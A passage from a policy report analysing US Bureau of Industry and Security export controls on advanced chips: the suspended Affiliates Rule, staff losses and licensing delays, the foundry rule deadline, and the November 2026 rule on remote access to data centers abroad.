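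The National Foreign Trade Council called full compliance on the first day "impossible" and said that a cautious company would have to check each customer again before every shipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that commercial screening services use different data, so two exporters could get different answers about the same customer. Most of these services probably could not yet add up the stakes of several listed owners. The association also warned that authorities in some countries might treat an investigation of a customer's military ties as espionage. Both trade groups lobby against controls, but their complaint about the data is believable because BIS also described ownership records in some countries as opaque.

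Those costs come from the rule's content and overnight start, and the suspensions have added the cost of preparing for a date that may move. The rule was due to take effect again on November 10, 2026. On September 23, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the truce would run until January 10, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS released the matching stay on November 5, 43 days later and five days before the rule was due to return. In the meantime, National Law Review (2026) told exporters that they were "left to assume" the suspension would continue, and advised them to prepare for the rule anyway.

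Some companies evidently prepared for the rule. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, from late November, cites a former BIS official who said that major companies were already updating their contracts for January. Law firms sell this kind of preparation, so they have a reason to stress it. Some of the work is still useful, because Treasury's ownership rule applies whatever BIS does. But Treasury's rule mainly covers Americans and dealings that pass through the United States, while BIS's controls still apply to American goods when foreigners resell them. A distributor in Malaysia that set up ownership checks for the Affiliates Rule may therefore have little other use for them.

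Advisers have disagreed about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) told clients that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. That appears to be wrong, because BIS stayed the amendment that created the duty.

Trade groups also predicted that customers would leave. The National Foreign Trade Council wrote that the obvious solution for the rest of the world was to "abandon your American suppliers", and the Semiconductor Industry Association expected foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. In a US-China Business Council survey, 56 percent of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls, and 49 percent said they had lost sales to other foreign firms. But the council appears to have surveyed its members before the rule existed, so the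 answers concern export controls in general. The figures also don't show how much the companies lost.

Research on tariffs gives better evidence that such losses last. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse their costly supply-chain moves* reports that during the 2018–19 trade conflict, American importers exposed to tariffs became 82 percent more likely to drop a Chinese supplier. They took three years on average to find a new one elsewhere in Asia. Many companies that have paid to switch may prefer to keep the new supplier after the restriction ends. If foreign buyers of American goods behave similarly, few can have finished switching in 42 days. But a deadline that moves by two months at a time gives them a reason to keep looking, and those who leave may not return when BIS suspends the rule again.

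### A security rule as a bargaining term

A rule that the government can reverse is useful in negotiations. The United States suspended a rule only six weeks old and got relief from controls on materials that its manufacturers badly needed. The exchange is less impressive if the Affiliates Rule provoked those controls, because then both sides only returned to where they had been in September. But China had probably prepared its measures earlier, since ten days is very little time to write six announcements, some of them covering goods made abroad, and it had already restricted seven rare earths in April. The rule gave China a justification for its controls and the United States something to trade. BIS had introduced it to stop diversion, though, and suspending it reopened that gap.

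Trading the rule away also weakened BIS's credibility. This was the second such exchange in 2025, after the one involving chip-design software and rare earth magnets. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that restricting minerals is an effective way to get American controls removed. American officials also have a harder time asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales for security if Washington suspends its own security rules for trade concessions.

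The truce now sets the timetable for the Affiliates Rule. When Bessent announced the extension, he also reviewed China's purchases of American farm goods, which were on track for soybeans and behind for other products. The future of the rule, which covers subsidiaries of military suppliers, therefore depends partly on agricultural trade. The truce has not stopped all new chip controls. BIS issued its rule on remote access ten days after the second stay was published.

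BIS's defenders can reply that slower rules leave known gaps open. If BIS had proposed the rule first, listed companies would have had months to stock up through their subsidiaries or to sell a few shares and drop below 50 percent. This is a good argument for the rule as BIS issued it in September 2025, but the suspension has greatly weakened it. The trade groups asked for delays of 60 or 120 days, far less than the 14 months listed companies will have had by January 10. Meanwhile, BIS can only add subsidiaries to the Entity List one at a time.

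With a 120-day delay, BIS could have answered the main comments and had a more workable rule in force by the end of January 2026. Beijing might still have demanded that the rule be suspended.

### The January deadline

In late November the rule was still due to return when the stay expires on January 10, and the two governments were negotiating another extension of the truce. China had matched the two-month extension by continuing to suspend its controls on 16 American companies and organizations (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). It also extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in this case until January 27 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). China could therefore see what BIS does with the Affiliates Rule before deciding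 whether to restore the ban.

The talks became harder on November 25, when Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which leaves less than four weeks to agree on an extension and publish it. BIS can extend the stay again with a notice of a few pages, and last time it released one five days before the deadline.

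## Staff, budget and licensing at the Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS would need lawyers, licensing officers and engineers to answer the comments on the Affiliates Rule and rewrite it, but it has lost many of them since 2024. The branch where they work had not grown in the decade before that, although the government came to use export controls far more.

### One branch for rules and licenses

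BIS does most of its export control work through two branches. Export Enforcement investigates violations. Export Administration reviews license applications, writes the rules and works with foreign governments on joint controls. Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, but Export Administration went only from 217 to 218. Enforcement grew from 171 to 247. Another 104 positions went to a new office, separate from export control work, that keeps foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains.

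GAO found that BIS's funding rose 52 percent after inflation over the period, but much of the increase paid for the new office and for controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024) reports that Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, said in March 2024 that the agency's budget for core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010.

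Export Administration's workload grew much faster than its staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 24,782 license applications in 2013, or 114 per position, and 37,943 in 2023, or 174 per position. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. Companies asked for fewer official classifications, which tell them which control list entry covers a product, but they waited 201 days on average for an answer in fiscal 2023, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

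It makes some sense for the same people to write rules and review licenses. Setting a limit on processing performance and deciding whether a particular buyer can have a particular chip both require knowing what chips can do and what buyers use them for. Officials who read applications every day also see what Chinese factories are ordering. The drawback is that drafting a large new rule takes these experts away from applications, and the rule brings in more applications and questions once it takes effect.

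Investigators also need licensing officers. Before prosecutors can charge a company with an illegal export, an officer usually has to determine whether the shipment needed a license. In fiscal 2023 BIS made 3,411 of these determinations, 1,476 for its own investigators and the rest for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

BIS does not have a long-term estimate of how many people its work requires. It last wrote a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, covering the years to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS could not say whether anyone had used it, because the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a newer assessment in March 2024, but it did not include the model in the material it provided. Officials also said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than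 a year ahead. Such budgets do make planning harder, but a long-term plan would help BIS argue for steadier funding. Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation that it write one.

### Who has left

By April 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent, according to federal personnel figures cited by Transport Topics. Bloomberg's reporters checked LinkedIn profiles and the agency's website and found that nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. This method finds departures more easily than new arrivals, so the net loss in the branch may be smaller.

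The senior staff who left are probably harder to replace. Ten of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. Nine of the officials who left had worked at BIS for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. The director of semiconductor licensing also left. In April the branch had only an acting head, because the White House had withdrawn its nominee the year before.

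The International Policy Office, which worked with allies on export controls, had no staff. In its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that American and allied controls still did not match in some areas, and that chipmaking equipment was a particular concern. BIS said Commerce was working with other governments on this, and Commerce has won promises on export controls through trade agreements. But its negotiators would have to work without the specialists who had dealt with the Dutch and the Japanese.

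A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person said BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. That would almost match the number lost, but most of the new money was for enforcement, and new employees would lack the departed staff's knowledge of why BIS worded its rules as it did.

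BIS has also cut itself off from some outside knowledge. Zheng (2026) writes in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey report for the US-China Business Council, that since 2025 BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of its six technical advisory committees, except those of the committee on emerging technology. One of the six had helped BIS replace the ambiguous computing score in the 2022 chip rule. BIS also postponed its annual conference for exporters.

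Soon after Under Secretary Kessler took over in March 2025, he urged staff to limit their contacts with companies, according to two people quoted in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. Companies mostly advise BIS to control less, which is a reason for caution. But BIS can discount a company's opinion about where a limit should go and still learn from its engineers whether the limit makes sense. BIS reported that its exporter services office still answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before.

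### The under secretary and the license files

Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that he had a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual cases. Under the regulations, the under secretary's only defined role in licensing is to settle appeals. BIS processes roughly 120 applications per working day, so spending even one minute on each would take two hours. Bloomberg also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well, and that Kessler told companies that complained of delays to call Lutnick.

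The administration disputes parts of this. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false, and said the administration had taken more control of the agency's work without causing a backlog. A White House spokesman described the bureau's approach as "nimble and hands-on" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. Neither denied that political appointees look at more licenses than before, so that is probably true, but whether it slows the bureau's work is disputed.

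The evidence for a pause in early 2025 is stronger. Bloomberg saw photographs of a licensing officer's written procedures, which showed that BIS had suspended processing and that the suspension was in force in March. People who attended a staff meeting in February 2026 said some of the audience groaned when Kessler told them there was no pause. He may have meant only that month, and the person familiar with operations disputed the account of the meeting.

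Not all of the slowdown comes from a shortage of staff. BIS boasted in its annual report that it had granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. She cited a Reuters report that BIS had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If that is right, staff had identified the companies and their superiors chose not to list them.

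Rules have also been delayed. BIS's annual report lists nine rules published in the Federal Register between January 20 and September 30, 2025, with a 130-day gap between April 25 and September 2. Its list for earlier in the fiscal year omits the December 2024 rules on memory and chipmaking equipment. In August 2025, sources told Reuters that several rules had been ready in draft for months, including one on subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS issued that rule at the end of September without having taken comments during those months. Miller & Chevalier described BIS as relatively inactive until mid-2026, when it began to signal more rulemaking.

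### How long a license takes

BIS has 90 days to handle a license application, including nine for a first look, after which other departments have 30 days to give their views. Only a few events, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question, stop the clock. Published figures for how long licensing takes range from five weeks to more than half a year. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, published in 2026, gives the longest.

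| Figure | Who counted, and when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS, fiscal 2023 | Average for all 37,943 applications it finished |
| 60 and 62 days | BIS, calendar 2024 and 2025 | Average for all applications it finished, about 30,500 of them in 2025 |
| 76 days | Semiconductor Industry Association, first half of 2025 | Average for its members' chip exports to allied countries |
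| 56 percent over 180 days | CSIS, January to March 2026 | Share of companies whose own average was that long |
| 66 percent at three months or more | Zheng, July 2026 | Share of companies with licenses pending that long |

The 38-day average is a poor guide to how long chip applications take because it covers applications of every kind. About half of those in fiscal 2023 were for military parts, spacecraft and firearms, most of which the State Department used to oversee. Applications for China took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to testimony by Estevez that the South China Morning Post reported.

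Warren compared 38 days with 62 and suggested that staff losses were to blame. But by BIS's numbers, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the departures. The 60-day figure is hard to check because BIS had not delivered its annual report for 2024 when Warren wrote, and the figure comes from a report issued by the next administration. Even if it is right, staffing may still matter. BIS finished about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, close to the share of Export Administration's staff that left. Other causes would also account for part of the drop. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the person familiar with BIS's operations said companies had filed 15 percent fewer applications than in 2024.

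The 76-day average for exports to allies may cover only a small group of difficult cases. According to the same person, BIS requires licenses for chips going to allied countries only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. Even so, BIS took about twice as long on these applications as it had on the average application two years earlier.

CSIS sent its survey to companies through three trade associations, two for the semiconductor industry and one for information technology. It asked each company for a single reply from the head of export compliance or someone similar. It received 41 replies, but ten were blank after the opening questions, leaving 31. About two-thirds of the companies were in semiconductors, and 94 percent had more than 500 employees. Some skipped questions, so 56 percent probably means about 15 companies. A third reported averages above 300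 days, and 22 percent said theirs were within the legal limit.

CSIS acknowledged weaknesses in its survey. The associations' members want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Nobody could check their answers. CSIS could not separate delays for China from delays for allies, although companies that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. The 135-day median comes from only seven companies. Zheng's survey also had 31 respondents, who also came from a trade group with an interest in the result, and some companies may have answered both surveys.

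The official 62-day average and the surveys can both be right. If 1,000 of the 30,500 applications in 2025 had taken 210 days each and the rest 57, the average would still have been 62. BIS also counts an application only when it has finished with it, so the average leaves out pending applications, even one that has sat untouched for a year. Zheng found that 31 percent of companies had licenses pending for one to two years. In its annual report, BIS in effect called its processing "expeditious" because the average was well under the 90-day limit, but that limit applies to each application, so the average doesn't show that BIS met it.

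The number of applications also doesn't show how much some of them matter. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications to sell H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). These covered 879,868 chips, an average of about 42,000 per application, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Nvidia said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. A long review was much easier to justify for these 21 applications than for most of the other 30,000.

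Several companies in the CSIS survey said license applications for China seemed to stop at the last stage while officials waited for instructions from BIS's leadership. If so, BIS is making policy without publishing it. A company that is refused a license can appeal or sell elsewhere, but one whose application is on hold can do neither with confidence. Some companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of their applications, which smaller exporters can't easily afford.

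Part of the wait for a license comes from the government's computer systems. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system, sends them to other departments on a classified one, and keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third. Defense and Energy officials told GAO that few of their staff had access to the third. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a formal dispute, which would get them the full file.

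### The foundry rule and its deadline

In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that gave its staff a large new task. The rule tells contract chipmakers, also called foundries, to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips. A foundry can set the presumption aside in some cases, depending on whether BIS has approved the chip's designer or the company that packages it, or whether the designer counts as "authorized" under the rule's criteria.

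Chip designers headquartered in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied places were automatically authorized until April 13, 2026. After that they would need to have applied for approval, and an application would keep them authorized for only 180 days. In that time BIS had to review the company and take the case to the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that also decides on the Entity List.

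On April 7, six days before the application deadline, BIS moved it to December 31, a delay of 262 days. BIS explained in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) that designers would have more time to apply and that it would have "additional time to process these applications". The original deadline had already given designers 452 days from the rule's publication.

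Without the extension, a Taiwanese designer that applied on the last day would have lost its status around October 10 if BIS had not yet ruled on its application. TSMC would then have had to presume that the designer's chips, even ordinary phone processors, were restricted. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former head of Export Administration, told S&P Global (2026) that the extension preserved the status quo and removed this worry. Others saw it as a tacit admission that BIS had fallen behind.

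Both readings fit, but BIS's estimates make the second more puzzling. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers and 75 more requests for advice. Twenty cases in eight months should be manageable even for a shrunken bureau. BIS did not say how many applications it already had, so the backlog may have been larger. If it was not, the delay probably came from a shortage of a few particular specialists or from files waiting for a decision by senior officials, and hiring more staff in general would not have fixed either problem.

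The extension also created a security risk. Until BIS approves designers individually, foundries can rely on where a designer has its headquarters. A Chinese buyer working through a design company in an allied country would probably find that test easier to pass than an individual review.

Companies have also had to keep up with changes to the rule. BIS published a correction 29 days after the rule itself, then extended the deadline. On November 19, 2026, 42 days before the new deadline, it changed the presumptions again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule on renting chips from data centers abroad. That rule left fewer ways around the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a license.

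### Where the money goes

Congress gave BIS $191 million a year from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of the fiscal 2025 money, about 10.5 percent, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Six Democratic senators called the withholding illegal.

Within months the administration was asking for a large increase instead. A House committee's bill for fiscal 2026 offered $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress enacted $235 million, 23 percent more than before but $68 million less than the House bill. The administration had wanted most of the new money for investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), which lists the defense-related part of the bureau's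 budget, proposed raising enforcement from $54.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $158.1 million, and Export Administration from $35.1 million to $41.4 million.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Under Secretary Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee that July, set out how the increase of $215 million would be spent:

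| Purpose | Increase requested | New positions | Share of the whole increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | $179 million | 370 | 83 percent |
| Export Administration: engineers and technical experts | $11.7 million | 38 | 5 percent |
| Investigations for tariffs on national security grounds | $20 million | 40 | 9 percent |

The figure of 40 analysts in the last row comes from Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Torres puts total enforcement spending at $255 million and Kessler puts it at $301 million, perhaps because they count shared costs differently. Either amount would be more than half of the budget.

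None of these sums is specifically for writing rules. Kessler said the 38 engineers and experts would support enforcement by making technical assessments and licensing determinations. BIS's investigators asked for about six determinations per enforcement position in fiscal 2023. At that rate, 370 more positions would bring about 2,200 more requests a year, or nearly 60 for each new expert. The experts might manage that, but they would have less time to help with rules or the license backlog. Mondaq notes that the budget request does not mention the backlog.

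There are good reasons to spend more on enforcement. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, and Kessler said his investigators had more cases than they could handle. Enforcement also brings in money. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Lutnick argued to House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). It is much harder to show a committee what an engineer saves by catching a mistake in a draft rule. But investigators have to enforce the rules that BIS's other branch writes, and for 139 days in 2023 and 2024 an error in those rules loosened controls on powerful computers.

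## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS is short of people who can write rules, and in November 2026 it issued a major rule that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. The rule restricts remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in data centers abroad. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries and tightens the terms for some chip designers.

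### How long the gap was open

After the 2023 revision, a Chinese company needed a license to buy an H100 anywhere in the world, but it could apparently rent one in Malaysia without a license. This followed from BIS's advice to companies that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale recalls. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this position is nearly twenty years old. It made sense for ordinary cloud services, but a company that trains an AI model on rented chips can copy the finished model home, so the location of the chips hardly matters.

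Chinese companies found the gap early. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, mostly because of data centers serving customers in China and partly because of smuggling.

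BIS knew about Chinese companies using data centers abroad by October 17, 2023, when it cited reports of the practice. The remote-access rule took effect 1,129 days later, on November 19, 2026. That is more than twice as long as BIS took to respond to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro or to control high-bandwidth memory.

Congress had also noticed the gap. Members of both parties introduced the first Remote Access Security Act in 2024, and American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that it could hold back AI development in the United States. The House passed a new version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a companion bill, but the legislation has not become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. That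 might explain some of the delay, but BIS eventually issued the rule without the new law.

In the meantime BIS addressed the renting of chips only in limited ways. In May 2025 it advised exporters to check data centers above 10 megawatts more closely. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 required Chinese buyers to screen anyone who rented the chips' computing power, so a data center in Shanghai had a clearer duty to check its customers than one in Malaysia.

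### What 12 million TPP means in practice

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

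An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center would cross the threshold of 12,000,000 with 758 of them, or 95 standard servers of eight. It would need 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. National Law Review worked out these numbers because BIS gave no hardware examples. The threshold is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a license. The 95 servers would draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the data center size that BIS told exporters in 2025 to watch for.

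BIS wrote that it wanted to stop embargoed countries' companies from training advanced models, but the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. At 16-bit precision, that is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The threshold makes more sense for limiting the running of finished models, which BIS also mentions, and for stopping a customer from splitting a large job across many small rentals.

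To prevent such splitting, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. A cloud company with networked sites in several countries may have to count its Chinese customers at all of them together. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for data centers run by American companies. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers without crossing the threshold at any of them.

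BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video or product to show a user, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule also leaves out data centers inside the United States because it covers exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company that needs BIS's approval to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia therefore doesn't need approval under this rule to rent them in Virginia. The bill in Congress aimed partly to close that gap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

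The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Commerce can add more without changing the text again. Shipments to these countries need a license whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates has its own terms, with an exception only for deals among preapproved companies.

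BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export control system. Most of the enforcement would have to happen on their territory, and they have not promised to help. Singapore's police say the country does not enforce other governments' unilateral export controls, although it does not condone businesses using Singapore to get around them.

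### Commerce, Treasury and Megaspeed

BIS announced the rule on Sunday, November 15, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The press had reported a relationship between him and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

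Megaspeed began in 2015 as a Chinese video game developer called 7Road International. It later became one of Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips, with estimated purchases of more than $4 billion, according to Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*, which carries CNN's reporting. The company denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illicit transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said on November 10 that his ministry had received no evidence against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, but the Singapore police were still investigating the company.

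The dispute inside the administration was about why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, according to Axios reporting summarized in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's memorandum on the company reportedly reached Lutnick in May. Under Secretary Kessler reportedly told other officials who raised the matter that it was for the secretary to decide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on November 5, and Lutnick reportedly answered that he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the conversation took place, but CNN also reported it, citing two people familiar with the matter.

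Lutnick held back, reportedly because a listing might worsen trade relations with China, and President Trump has said that this may have been the reason. The same trade-off led the administration to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The White House said on November 12 that the president had complete confidence in Lutnick.

Bessent criticized Commerce on television the next day, saying Trump had made it clear that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above A100s", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department*. That doesn't fit the administration's own policy, since it had been licensing sales of the H200, which has more than three times the A100's TPP, since January.

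BIS's announcement came two days later and included its remark about who had written the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce for international trade, called this distancing unprecedented and said it might point to a breakdown in coordination between departments. He also thought that such public quarrels confuse businesses, allies and China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report.

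The remark also matters for how well the rule will work. The rule went out in Kessler's name, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed two of its own directors as contacts for questions. BIS staff will have to interpret a text that their agency says others wrote, and review the resulting applications. If the officials at Treasury and the National Security Council who wrote it intended a particular reading of an unclear passage, companies have no obvious way to ask them.

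The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The rule is 132 pages long, too much to write in a week, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". But the rule solved part of the Megaspeed problem without a listing, because new shipments of advanced chips to the company in Singapore or Malaysia now need a license. This is milder than a listing, which could have covered much more than chips, and BIS reviews the license applications case by case.

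### Four days from release to effect

The rule became binding on November 19, four days after its release. Data centers already renting large amounts of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license. Comments are due on January 19, less than a month before that deadline, and BIS has never answered comments on a chip rule that quickly.

The risk that buyers would stockpile chips was a good reason to act quickly on the five countries. It was a much weaker reason to rush the control on renting, because nobody can stockpile computing time. A Chinese developer with advance notice could hurry to finish a training run, but BIS accepted that risk anyway by giving existing services 90 days. It could have issued the license requirement for the five countries immediately and taken comments on the data center control for 30 days, which would have added less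 than 3 percent to the time the gap had already been open. In the meantime, it could have sent letters to the suppliers of the largest data centers.

The political reason for haste was probably stronger. Commerce was under pressure to act, which gave Treasury and the National Security Council an opportunity, and a proposed rule would have given opponents inside and outside the government months to block it. BIS had already withdrawn one draft rule on chip exports in March. Denying opponents that time is an advantage of an interim final rule, though it does not improve the text.

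Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies had generally expected some of the changes, but that the unexpected ones will have major implications for many industries. For example, foundries and chip packagers now need a license to send certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of mostly allied countries can be authorized. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israel, and expects immediate disruption for designers there that BIS has not already approved.

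BIS said the changes to the foundry rule would let it oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. That makes sense for a Chinese designer operating through a third country, but Israel has a large chip-design industry that works closely with American companies. If BIS meant to include Israel, it could have told designers there to apply for approval beforehand. If it did not, even a short comment period would have caught the mistake.

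The customer checks will affect more companies. A chip supplier has to obtain a data center's own screening of its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country has direct or indirect ownership or control of them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The supplier also has to consider whom the data center's customers are working for, because the rule covers a company from a permitted country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. Although BIS had just extended the stay of the Affiliates Rule, it now wanted foreign data centers to check for ownership of any size.

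BIS also reinterprets an older rule. Since 2023, the EAR have required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in an embargoed country. BIS now says this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that such a company receives. In its view, the requirement also covers chips for a data center where the company is the exclusive or main remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. BIS tells companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

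BIS's reading is reasonable for a shell company that imports chips for a single Chinese client. But BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, and it supported a bill to change that. A Malaysian operator that leased 60 percent of its data center to a Chinese company in 2024 could reasonably have believed it was following American law, and now it has to decide whether to report itself for a violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". If BIS had read the phrase this way since 2023, it could have said so in a one-paragraph answer on its website.

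### Whether BIS needed a new law

ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. It doesn't mention renting computing power. The strength of BIS's position depends on what has happened to the chips.

| Situation | What BIS requires | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips going to a data center abroad that rents to covered companies | A license before export | Strong: BIS has long controlled exports by end use |
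| Chips already abroad, when the operator begins renting above the threshold | A license from whoever makes the change | Arguable: BIS treats the new use as a transfer, though no chip moves |
| A data center that was already renting above the threshold before the rule | A license by February 17, or possible "future export restrictions" | Weak: neither the user nor the use has changed |
| Chips in the United States | Nothing | BIS would probably need a new law |

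WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that a license would lift for services that began before the rule. BIS may not need such a prohibition in practice, because a data center that ignores the deadline can expect trouble buying its next chips, and most operators will care more about that than about the statutory argument.

The Remote Access Security Act is the best evidence against BIS's claim of authority. The House described the bill as expanding BIS's authority, which implies that BIS did not already have it, and BIS's support for the bill points the same way. BIS can reply that legislators often pass laws to settle a doubt, and the Institute for Security and Technology did describe the bill as a clarification. BIS also regulates the chips themselves, which remain subject to American rules after export. That argument is reasonable for new shipments and changes in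 use, but it is hard to reconcile with the old advice when a foreign company keeps providing the same service with chips it bought lawfully.

Since ECRA rules out most ordinary challenges to export rules, a company that sued would have to argue that BIS exceeded its legal authority. No one appears to have sued by early December, and BIS does not seem to have issued corrections or formal guidance. Law firms were still advising clients to send comments, especially on the threshold and on how to add up linked data centers. A legal challenge is more likely after February 17, when BIS may have to refuse a license to a data center with a contract to serve Chinese customers.

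## Proposals for faster, more open and better-staffed rulemaking

BIS left the gap in its rules on rented computing power open for more than three years, then gave companies four days before the new rule took effect. Members of Congress, think tanks and former officials have proposed changes that would make BIS act sooner, explain more and employ more people who understand chips. Some of these changes are in bills that Congress may pass within weeks, but others are not in any of the main bills.

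### Reviewing chip limits on a schedule or by formula

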